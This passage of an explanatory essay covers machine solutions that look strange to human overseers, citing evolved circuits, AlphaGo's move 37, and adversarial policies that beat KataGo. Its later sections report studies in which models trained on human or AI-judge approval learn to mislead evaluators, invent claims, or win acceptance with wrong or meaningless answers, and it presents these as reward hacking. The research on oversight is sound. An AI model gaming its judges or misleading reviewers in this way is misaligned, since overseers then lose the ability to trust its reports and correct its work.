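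Most of Opus's proofs were close to Euclid's. About 68% followed the same path at a different level of detail, about 5% cited exactly the same things, and about 27% took a different route. Different routes were more common for harder propositions, rising from 10% where the human proof was shortest to 69% where it was longest. That fits the idea that strangeness grows with the number of available options. This doesn't mean better models are always stranger. Of the two newer models, GPT-6 Astra took a different route for 161 propositions, more than Opus did in any of its attempts, but Claude Fable 5.1 did so for only 34. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) also found systematic differences between the strategies of people and models on 4,895 harder problems.

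*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) examines whether machine-written proofs are less modular by comparing 96 projects from OpenAI's collection with mathlib, the main library of proofs in the language Lean. A proof becomes shorter if its author proves each repeated piece once and then reuses it. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the shortening possible this way, and OpenAI's achieve 31%. Among proofs that don't use automated proof tools, the figures are 86% and 55%. Mathlib's contributors write for a shared library, so they have more reason than most mathematicians to make their work reusable.

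Aryal also found more ordinary explanations for some apparent differences. OpenAI's proofs are longer mainly because they use more automated tools. Their mix of steps also differs from mathlib's, by 5.8 times as much as a random part of mathlib differs from the rest, but this comparison doesn't account for differences in subject matter.

### Options that people never consider

Some solutions surprise people who knew enough to think of them. Yudkowsky calls this *missing the weird alternative*. Someone proposes a goal for an AI system, thinks of a pleasant way to achieve it, and never looks for a less pleasant way that would achieve more.

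His main example, retold in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a proposal by the machine-learning researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. He suggested giving a very capable AI system the single goal of finding simple explanations for what it observes. He expected such a system to value the people who produce science and art, because both involve finding simple patterns. But the system could do far better by building devices that turn a short secret number into complicated-looking data and then reveal the number. Many times a second, each device would supply a puzzling observation with a very simple explanation, without needing any people.

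Yudkowsky has several guesses, none based on experiments, about why people miss such options. People may mostly think of actions they would be willing to take, so someone with a stuck jar doesn't consider dynamite. He notes that chess players are a problem for this guess, because they manage to look for the moves they would least like their opponent to make. People may be able to search from another point of view, but only with deliberate effort. They may also stop searching too early. Once they have shown that being kind to people would produce *some* of what the system optimizes for, they don't ask whether something else would produce more.

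Natural selection has surprised biologists in a similar way, because it also finds solutions without regard for human tastes. Some biologists had wondered why foxes don't evolve to eat fewer rabbits and so avoid famine. In the late 1970s, Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under artificial conditions that favoured groups whose numbers grew slowly. According to *Taking the AI's Perspective*, some of the beetles became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some became cannibals that ate larvae. None evolved to eat less, which is what a person might have hoped for. Natural selection is very different from a trained AI system, so the beetles show only that a search can succeed in a way its designers would not have chosen.

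### Reasons to expect familiar solutions

Unlike natural selection, language models learn mainly from what people have written. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, made this point in a December 2025 talk, speaking only for himself. He argued that training on so much human material makes human-like concepts available to a model, and mentioned that researchers find many features inside models that people can interpret. He was talking about what AI systems might want, and still thought it plausible that their motives would be alien. But the same training should also pull their solutions towards human ones.

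Artiles and colleagues saw this pull toward human examples in practice. When people ask ordinary language models for new research ideas, the models tend to recombine whatever is already fashionable. Leading models produced a less varied set than the purpose-built search did, even when they were given the complete list of 273 ideas and told to choose novel combinations. So a model that could examine a million options may not do so. Developers can weaken this pull by rewarding a model for results, whatever method it uses.

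Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, tested how much people and models varied in the correct solutions they gave. Their 100 main puzzles each had between three and eight solutions. They gave puzzles to 521 people, and a hundred times each to three models. They scored variety from 0, for always giving the same solution, to 1, for giving every solution equally often. People averaged 0.82, and the models between 0.29 and 0.48. On sudoku, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.02, which means it gave the same solution almost every time. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people.

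The comparison is slightly unfair because it compares many different people with repeated attempts by one model. Small puzzles also leave little room for a wide search. Still, the models' answers were unlike people's even though the models covered a narrower range. Some strangeness may therefore come from different habits. If so, overseers should find it easier to get used to than strangeness from a vast search, because habits repeat.

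How surprising an agent's solutions can be also depends on the problem. If a problem has only a few good solutions and people already know them, a smarter agent can only repeat them. *Rich domain*, a short note on the AI Alignment Forum, ranks some examples from least to most rich. It starts with tic-tac-toe as a purely logical game and moves up through chess and Go. Tic-tac-toe between real players, who can cheat, comes after Go, and the human brain, the internet and the world as a whole come last.

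At the other extreme, a space of options may be too large for any agent to search completely. A design with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰ versions, and a computer checking a billion of them per second would need around 40 trillion years. An agent can succeed in such a space only if it has something like good intuition about which few options are worth examining.

Chess programs can find strange moves by judgement or by exhaustive calculation. A strong program can pick out a promising move in a position far too complicated to work through completely, and people can often learn something from its choice. For positions with only a few pieces left, computers have worked out the result of every one. The resulting tables can include forced wins fifty moves long in which no person can find a plan. Nobody could make such a table for the whole of chess, let alone for medicine. A superintelligent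 system might therefore never find the best treatments for ageing if finding them requires checking every possibility, but if good judgement can lead to them, it might find many that people would not.

Finally, a solution that people have to live with may need to be familiar in order to be good. A city plan that moved traffic perfectly would still fail if residents couldn't find their way home. This gives familiar options a bigger head start in the toy model, where even a head start of two standard deviations takes millions of alternatives to overcome.

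### Predicting the result without the method

An overseer may be able to predict that an agent's solution will work without being able to predict the solution itself. This is called Vingean uncertainty. As the agent becomes more skilled, the overseer becomes more confident about the result, even though the agent's actions become harder to predict.

The prediction requires knowing the agent's goal as well as its skill. Let *g* be the probability that the agent is aiming at what the overseer wants, and *s* the probability that it succeeds if it is. Let *b* be the probability that the overseer gets what they want as a side effect when the agent is aiming at something else. The chance of a good result is then *gs* + (1 − *g*)*b*.

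Suppose *g* is 0.8. A mediocre agent might have *s* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.3, which gives a 62% chance of a good result. A brilliant agent might have *s* = 0.99 but *b* = 0.05, because an agent that pursues a different goal very effectively is more likely to push the things the overseer cares about to extremes. Its chance of a good result is about 80%. More skill would add almost nothing to that, since the remaining doubt is nearly all about the goal.

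Skill (*s*) can be easier to recognise than a goal (*g*). In an example from Arbital, people find a huge alien machine. They could tell from its metal pipes and superconducting cables that something intelligent had designed it to move energy around efficiently, without knowing what the energy was for.

Arbital suggests that an observer might infer an agent's goal by looking for a short description of what its past actions have caused. This helps, but several goals can fit the same record. A driver who has always delivered passengers on time may want them to arrive or may only want the fare, and nobody can tell which until someone offers the driver more money to go elsewhere.

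Deep Blue's programmers knew that its goal was to win because they had written the rule by which it compared moves. The developers of a language model instead train it on examples and rewards, then have to infer what it has learned to pursue from its behaviour and whatever they can understand of its internal workings.

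## Which strange machine solutions turned out to work, and how did people find out?

Computers have used search to find several solutions that experts first took for mistakes. The best-documented ones come from electronics, the board game Go and experimental physics, where people could measure the result or play the game out. Some of these solutions worked, some only seemed to, and in a few cases nobody has fully explained the result.

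### Circuits evolved on real hardware

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic circuit. Such an algorithm tests a population of random designs, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this many times. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by giving a steady high voltage for one and zero for the other.

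The algorithm could use 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip, but no clock or outside components that could measure time. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, and the cycles of the tones last about 100,000 times longer, so the task was a little like measuring days with parts that react in a second. According to *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), many people thought it could not be done.

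The algorithm loaded each design onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. After 220 generations of 50 designs each, the best circuit did little more than copy its input. By generation 2,550 it was producing waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. By about generation 4,100 he could see no errors on an oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time. The run took two to three weeks.

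Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. The circuit needed only about a third of the 100. Some of those had no path of connections to the output, yet the circuit did worse when he held them constant, in one case much worse. He suspected they influenced their neighbours through the power wiring or electromagnetic effects. The cells are made of transistors that can take any voltage between on and off, and the evolved circuit depended on this, whereas a human designer treats the cells as switches that are either on or off.

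The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly across the ten-degree range of temperatures it had been exposed to during the run, but began to make errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the best design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. After another 100 generations, it worked perfectly there too. So the circuit was a sound solution for one corner of one chip at roughly room temperature, but would have been unsuitable for manufacture.

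Thompson later worked out most of how the circuit operated. It produced its output within 200 billionths of a second after each pulse of the tone ended, although he detected no activity during the pulse that might have measured its length. The unconnected cells lay beside important signal paths and slightly changed the delays along them. He never established how the chip retained the length of the pulse. Neither simulations nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect, so his best guess was a slow build-up of electric charge somewhere in the silicon. He did show that the circuit was very unlikely to run well for months and then suddenly fail, because every cycle of the tone reset it to the same state.

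A related experiment shows how a strange solution can earn a high score without working. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes attempts to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Layzell wanted 25,000 cycles per second from ten transistors, without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so at first the algorithm had nothing to improve on. Layzell therefore gave some credit for a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

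Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their signals were weak and erratic. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The algorithm sampled each circuit for only two thousandths of a second, and over that time the radio waves were steady enough to look like oscillation. This was reward hacking, because Layzell had asked for an oscillator and these circuits would have stopped producing their signal if somebody had switched off the computers. People often retell it as a story about machine inventiveness, and a radio built from those parts is inventive.

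The real oscillators also behaved oddly. Replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones shifted the frequency by as much as 30%. Some circuits stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed to ground through it. A normal check with an oscilloscope would not have revealed this dependence, because the circuits would have worked every time.

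### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than their opponent. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players knew this kind of move but normally made it closer to the edge.

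The live commentators could not begin to judge Move 37, according to a Wired report quoted in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016). A participant in the forum discussion *What was so great about Move 37* recalls that the commentator Michael Redmond put the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it, assuming somebody had entered the move wrongly. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply.

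Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of the move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional player who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the year before, explains on Google Arts & Culture that this was the program's estimate of how likely a human player was to choose it. AlphaGo could make such estimates because it had first learned from thousands of games between experts. The figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. The board had more than 300 empty points at the time, and experts would almost never have played on most of them because those moves were bad. Lee's move 78 in game four had the same estimate, and it helped him win his only game of the match.

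AlphaGo won game two, but winning a 211-move game is weak evidence that any one move was good. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37, and asks who except AlphaGo could have checked that commentary. Stronger programs later made such a check possible. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that the open-source program KataGo would have made one exchange of stones elsewhere and then played move 37.

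KataGo's main developer was less enthusiastic about move 37 in the forum discussion. Before calculating any continuations, a recent version of the program's neural network puts about 25% of its preference on the move. AlphaGo's 1 in 10,000 was a forecast of what people would do, so both figures fit a move that was bizarre to human players but fairly ordinary to a strong program. The developer added that the move hardly changed the evaluation of the game, that other moves were about equally good, and that Lee answered it well. Move 37 was sound, but it is famous more for surprising people than for affecting the result.

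The developer also doubts that anybody can usefully explain the move in words. Its immediate continuations are easy to see, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting shapes will be worth having 50 or 100 moves later. There is no hidden trick that a player could find by calculating far enough ahead. Professionals have since practised a great deal with programs and may now feel that such a move is right, though they might struggle to say why.

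### Experiments that physicists would not have designed

The physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues use software to design experiments. One of its designs looked like a mistake, but within a few years it had become a working apparatus. The design concerned entanglement, in which two particles share a single quantum state, so measuring one affects what an observer can predict about the other. Since 1993, physicists have known how to entangle two particles that have never interacted. They start with two entangled pairs and make a joint measurement on one particle from each pair, which leaves the other two entangled.

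Krenn's student Soren Arlt asked the group's program, PyTheus, for the best way of doing this. The resulting layout looked nothing like the established one. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn recalls in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. The design used ideas from separate research on the interference of several photons. It arranges the light sources so that nobody could tell, even in principle, which source produced which pair of photons. This is enough to entangle distant photons without starting from entangled pairs or making the joint measurement.

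Krenn would have wrongly rejected the design if he had gone by his first impression, but his group confirmed it with a separate mathematical analysis. A team at Nanjing University then built it and reported in *Entangling independent particles by path identity* (2024) that it worked. They did not have to measure both of the helper photons. *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (2025) extends the principle to more complicated kinds of entanglement, shared across several separate places.

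Krenn also worked with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari on detectors for gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that colliding black holes send out. The American observatory LIGO detects these waves by bouncing laser light along two four-kilometre arms and measuring tiny changes in their length. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in Physical Review X in 2025) reports that ten mirrors and beam splitters can form more than 100 million layouts. The researchers' program, Urania, started from a general template with hundreds of adjustable settings and used about 1.5 million hours of processor time to search for better detectors.

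The researchers compared the new designs with Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors. They optimised Voyager's settings for each range of frequencies, so a new design could beat it only by having a better layout. In simulation, about 50 did. The best were between 2.2 and 5.3 times as sensitive at some frequency in their target range. Moderate gains in sensitivity matter a lot because a detector that can pick up signals from twice as far away covers eight times the volume of space. One design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was 4.1 times as sensitive on average, which might allow it to observe nearly 70 times as many of them.

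Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the raw designs had no sense of symmetry or beauty and were "just a mess". He said that even after the team had removed the parts that contributed nothing, he would have called the result ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. It took months to understand. One design sends the light through an extra three-kilometre loop before detecting it. The team concluded that this probably uses a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had pursued in an experiment. Another design, meant for observing supernovae, uses the pressure of light on ten-gram mirrors to amplify the signal about a thousandfold while amplifying the noise only a little.

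These detectors exist only in simulation, and the team found that simulations can mislead. Urania calculated the sensitivity at 100 frequencies across each range. When it used fewer, it returned designs with extremely narrow peaks of sensitivity exactly at the frequencies it tested, which would have been useless for real signals. After simplifying their best designs, the team also found that heat would make some of the mirrors jitter far too much, so they had to optimise the designs again with mirrors at least five metres apart instead of ten centimetres. They say that controllability and tolerance to lost light, among other things, still need study. The evidence for the entanglement design, which physicists have built, is much stronger than the evidence for the detectors, although the headline in Quanta Magazine says simply that the strange experiments work.

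Nobody had found either design before the programs did, even though thousands of people had thought about LIGO for decades. Krenn and Champion (2026) go further and write that such programs have discovered setups "that no human physicists could find", which the record doesn't support. Physicists could follow both designs once they had them, and the detector's most puzzling feature seems to rest on already published theory.

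### Wireless chips and antennas

Chips for wireless communication contain small metal structures that guide and combine high-frequency signals. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* explains that engineers usually start from a familiar arrangement of standard parts and adjust its dimensions until it performs as required. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University instead trained a neural network to predict how a metal pattern of any shape will behave, then had a computer search for patterns that behave as the engineer specifies.

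*Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the method on several complicated structures and on complete circuits, with each design taking minutes. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said of the results, as quoted by MathWorks. His co-author Uday Khankhoje said they go against engineers' usual rules of thumb.

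The metal obeys the ordinary laws of electromagnetism, and a simulator can calculate the current at every point, but engineers cannot divide the pattern into parts and say what each part is for. They can still test it by feeding a signal into a finished chip and measuring what comes out.

Other engineers have taken up similar methods. *Generative Deep-Learning Design of Single- and Dual-Polarized Four-Port MIMO Antennas* (2026) describes a way to design antennas that send and receive on the same frequency at the same time, so the outgoing signal must not leak into the receiver. Each design starts as a grid of pixels. An evolutionary algorithm, descended from the kind Thompson used, changes the pattern, and a neural network predicts how much signal each version would reflect or leak. The engineers required the patterns to be symmetrical, which leaves fewer patterns to search and also rules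 out asymmetrical designs like those that baffled Adhikari.

Thompson's algorithm tested every design on the chip itself. Using a network's predictions instead makes the search much faster, but if the network overrates certain patterns, a search for the highest score will tend to pick them, so engineers need to make and measure at least some of the winning designs. *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* describes doing this for thin patterned sheets that filter or absorb radio waves. The team aimed for better performance than anyone had published, and built and tested three different sheets that the computer had designed. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* reports that a team there used a similar search to find the shape of a microwave power splitter without starting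 from a fixed layout.

### Superhuman programs that lose to odd play

Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that it would be a mistake to trust every odd move by a Go program, even one as strong as the program that played move 37. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is far stronger than any human. The attacking program was not good at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat it.

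Its main method was to get KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring from outside. A competent human can see that the ring is in danger, but KataGo played elsewhere, still estimating that it would win, until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned the method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help during the games.

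An ordinary club player watching those games would have been right to call KataGo's neglect of the ring a blunder rather than assume it had a deeper purpose. KataGo had earned its good record against people and other programs, but in positions that arise when both sides try to play well, and those positions almost never include the ring. So a good record can be a poor guide even within a single game, and a strange move is often a sign that the position is unlike those in the record.

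The weakness has been hard to remove. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested that defence, as well as training the program against a series of new attackers and building it on a different type of neural network. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers could still beat every defended program.

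The original attack also worked to some extent against other Go programs. Programs trained in similar ways can share weaknesses, which makes one less reliable as a check on another. KataGo's agreement with AlphaGo about move 37 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two experts who learned the game independently, although nothing suggests that both programs were wrong about that move.

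People who know these programs well had noticed other weak points. A blog post from the trading firm Jane Street about training KataGo on one very hard problem lists unusual shapes and large-scale fights as weaknesses of modern programs. KataGo's main developer says that top professionals still occasionally calculate better than the programs in sharp fights, although nobody outplays them in general judgement. Lantz's *Go Lives* discusses a match in which Shin Jinseo, the strongest human player, lost the first game to KataGo and then won the next two. Shin had a head start worth roughly one extra move, but his wins still show that a very good human can sometimes exploit errors by a program that is superhuman overall.

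### Which stories people hear

The famous cases are a poor sample of the strange solutions machines have produced, because people publicize the ones that work. Researchers usually delete failed runs or mention them only in passing. Thompson, for example, gives one sentence to the earlier experiments in which he scored circuits more crudely and got nothing useful.

This effect could be large. Suppose machines produce 1,000 strange proposals and 20 of them are sound. If people write about half of the sound ones and one in 200 of the unsound ones, readers will hear of ten successes and about five failures. They may conclude that most strange proposals work, when only 2% do.

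Nobody knows how often strange machine solutions work, and the rate must vary greatly with the task and with how much testing a proposal has already passed. Half of Layzell's runs produced a working oscillator, but simpler scoring rules had failed before he chose one that made success more likely. Urania's published designs had all beaten a strong competitor in simulation, so they were much more likely to be sound than a layout picked at random from its early attempts. Before using these cases to judge a new proposal, an overseer would want to know how many candidates the researchers discarded and what test the ones they kept had passed.

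Some failures do become famous. Bird and Layzell's radio did, mainly because it is funny and because somebody looked at the signal and worked out what had happened. Correct designs that people wrongly rejected are also missing from the stories. Krenn's group checked the entanglement design even though he was convinced it was wrong, but nobody can count the designs that other people threw away because they thought the designs were wrong.

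## What goes wrong when overseers go by how a solution looks?

Suppose a system produces 1,000 solutions. Of these, 700 are sound and 300 are unsound, and some of each kind look strange to the overseer:

| | Looks familiar | Looks strange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| **Unsound** | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| **Total** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 solutions, accepts the 600 that look familiar, and rejects the rest. A third of the accepted solutions are unsound, and three quarters of the rejected ones are sound. If each sound solution accepted gains one unit and each unsound one accepted loses one, the overseer gains 200 units. They would do better to accept all 1,000 without looking, which would gain 400.

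This illustration probably makes appearance seem a worse guide than it usually is. The overseer does badly because sound solutions look strange more often than unsound ones do (43% against 33%). If instead 100 of the sound solutions and 200 of the unsound ones looked strange, the same rule would accept 700 solutions, and only one in seven of them would be unsound. Strangeness would then be a useful warning, as it probably is in everyday work.

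A strange appearance is a less useful warning that a solution is unsound when a very capable system finds many sound solutions that look strange. It also becomes less useful when people select solutions, or train the system that produces them, by how the solutions look, because the unsound solutions people accept are then the ones that look right.

### Choosing the solution that looks best

Overseers often have to pick one solution from many. Let *V* be a solution's true value and let the judged score be *J* = *V* + error. Suppose true values and errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. True values have variance 1 and errors have variance *s*². The expected true value of a solution with judged score *J* is then

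*J* / (1 + *s*²).

If *s* is 1, half of a high score is error on average. If *s* is 2, four fifths of it is.

The best-looking of 1,000 solutions has a judged score about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, and the standard deviation of the judged scores is √(1 + *s*²). Its expected true value is therefore about 3.24/√(1 + *s*²), compared with 3.24 if the overseer made no errors. With *s* = 1, the best-looking solution has a judged score of about 4.6 but an expected true value of only about 2.29. With *s* = 2, the judged score rises to about 7.2 and the expected true value falls to about 1.45.

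Decision theorists call this disappointment the optimizer's curse. It happens even if the overseer is unbiased, because overrated solutions are more likely to come first. A wider search makes the disappointment larger. With *s* = 2 and a million solutions, the winner has a judged score of about 10.9 and is worth about 2.2. That is more than 1.45, so with errors of this kind the overseer still does better by searching more widely and choosing by score.

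The formula also gives a fair reason to be wary of strange solutions, because overseers judge them less accurately, which makes *s* larger. A score of 4 implies an expected true value of 3.2 for a familiar design that the overseer judges well (*s* = 0.5), but only 0.8 for a strange one that they judge badly (*s* = 2). An overseer who discounts scores this way will reject some excellent strange solutions. They can reject fewer of these without accepting more bad ones only by judging strange solutions more accurately.

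### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but an overseer's real errors may not follow that pattern. Suppose *s* is 1, but one solution in 1,000 also has a feature that fools the overseer into adding 20 points to its score. About 63% of batches of 1,000 will contain at least one such solution, and one of them will win. The winner's expected true value falls from 2.29 to about 1, although the overseer judges 99.9% of solutions as well as before.

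In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out what happens as selection becomes increasingly demanding. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is huge, it is usually because one of them is huge, not because both are fairly large.

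Suppose somebody accepts only solutions that score above a threshold, and keeps raising the threshold. If the errors in the scores are independent of true value and have much heavier tails than true values do, the average true value of the accepted solutions falls back toward the average of all solutions. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. If the errors are independent and have thin enough tails, as normally distributed errors do, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted solutions rises without limit.

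They prove a related result about training. Developers commonly penalise a model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, hoping to keep it to outputs that the scoring system judges accurately. But if the scoring system's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can stay arbitrarily close to its earlier behaviour and still get an arbitrarily high average score through rare outputs with enormous scores.

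This is a warning about what could happen. Kwa and colleagues examined scores from two reward models, which are programs trained to predict how people will rate an answer, and the scores mostly appeared to have thin tails. But their reassuring theorems also assume that errors are independent of true value, which they say seems to be false in practice. Capping the score would prevent the catastrophic case, but a person marking out of ten can still give a ten to a wrong solution that looks right.

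### Training models on human approval

The formulas assume that overseers' errors are accidental, but a system trained on overseers' scores can learn where those errors occur. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to imitate the ratings, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the training rewards those answers too.

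Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on human judges. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program and could run tests on it. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their work more often. The figures below give the percentage of unsound work that people approved, and the percentage of all work that they judged wrongly:

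| Task | Unsound work approved, before → after training | All work judged wrongly, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model made for the task | 41.0 → 65.1 | 42.9 → 58.5 |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7 → 70.2 | 40.8 → 48.2 |
| Programs | 29.6 → 47.9 | 31.3 → 45.7 |

The students were at least as careful with the programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. Those programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests, but incorrect programs often passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

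In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found serious flaws. The software had cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model was given only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without the passage, so it had no information to determine which answer was right.

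Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three training setups with a newer model, the full passages and a reward model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human study or the other two setups, but they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They report that Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues still think training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment measures how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

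The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model's work after the model is trained in a way that makes its work more persuasive. The repeat experiment suggests that this is to be expected when the judge giving the reward cannot check the work. The original reward model could not check an answer against the passage, so it could reward only how convincing the argument sounded. Similarly, an overseer who cannot follow a strange solution can judge little more than how convincing it looks.

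Rewarding persuasion directly has a larger effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained only to change a listener's beliefs. In one set of tests with stubborn listeners, the models invented about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. Few developers would choose that reward, but an approval score rewards nearly the same thing when the person giving it cannot check the claims.

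### Training against model judges

Developers now often have another AI model judge the work, because human judgement is slow and expensive. These judges make many errors even before anyone trains a system against them. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 13 automated judges that had to decide whether a robot had completed its task. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a small set of code projects, but it agreed on 51.9% of the full set.

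Judges sometimes approve work on little more than an impression that it probably succeeded. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, gave judges records of AI agents carrying out 300 tasks on websites. In one comparison, a judge approved 26.7% of one agent's attempts when asked whether they had probably succeeded, but 14.5% when asked whether the record supported that conclusion. That agent's lead over a competitor shrank from 8.3 percentage points to 1.3. Other judges showed smaller changes.

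Training against a judge can make such errors much more common. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The model judged its answers without access to the correct ones. To keep its accuracy low, Zhou made it answer without working through the problem. The share of answers it accepted as judge rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was right stayed at about 20%.

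The new errors also fooled judges that were not used in the training. A panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, approved 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the correct one, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's verdicts did not become inflated.

Simple algebra shows which tasks are most at risk. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *r* the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge then overstates the share of right answers by

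(1 − *a*)*f* − *ar*.

A judge can overstate a system's accuracy, *a*, by at most 1 − *a*, which leaves little room for overstatement when the system is nearly always right. When the model was right 20% of the time, Zhou measured an overstatement of about 74 percentage points, out of a possible 80. When the model could work through its answers and was right 84% of the time on a related set of problems, the overstatement was about 9 points. The danger is therefore greatest on hard tasks, where people would most like help.

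When Zhou told the same judge to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72% of the wrong ones, but it accepted only about 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. An overseer who can't would commit to a wrong answer and then reject a sound solution for disagreeing with it.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, varied the judge as well as the model. In 12 pairings, small models trained on school mathematics against judges that were mostly larger. The judges accepted 16% to 56% of wrong answers before training and 47% to 99% late in training. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. With one of the smaller judges, it fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept almost every answer.

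Rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about five points, so the judges' verdicts were the reason it failed to improve when the judges set the reward. The smaller model did not clearly improve with either reward, so its lack of progress may have had other causes.

One of the accepted answers contained an ordinary addition error. The model had to add up the pictures drawn by three people. It correctly worked out that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge in the experiment accepted the answer, and its familiar, orderly layout may have made the error easier to miss.

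Wang found that trained models deceived better judges less thoroughly. But Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that the more accurate of two judges can be easier to exploit. In 12 of their 36 training runs, which used seven judges, the model learned to earn reward by producing meaningless answers that the judge accepted by mistake. On hard problems, this happened in all three runs with a judge that was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, but in only one of three runs with a judge that was 93.3% accurate.

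The two results are compatible. Wang measured how well judges told right answers from wrong ones among the model's usual attempts, where most of the errors were fluent but incorrect solutions. Lyu and colleagues studied odd answers that models rarely produce, and a judge's record on ordinary work is little guide to how it will handle those. A flaw in a judge does no harm during training until the model happens to produce an answer that exploits it. The model always first exploited the kind of answer with the highest product of two numbers: how often the model produced it before training and how often the judge accepted it.

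All 12 cases involved hard problems, where an empty answer that the judge accepts may be the only attempt that earns any reward, so training reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem, the model can earn the reward with a correct answer. However, Lyu and colleagues had planted the empty answers in the starting models, and models without this planted behavior did not learn it in the time available. The results show which flaws models will learn to exploit first, but not how often they will do so in normal use.

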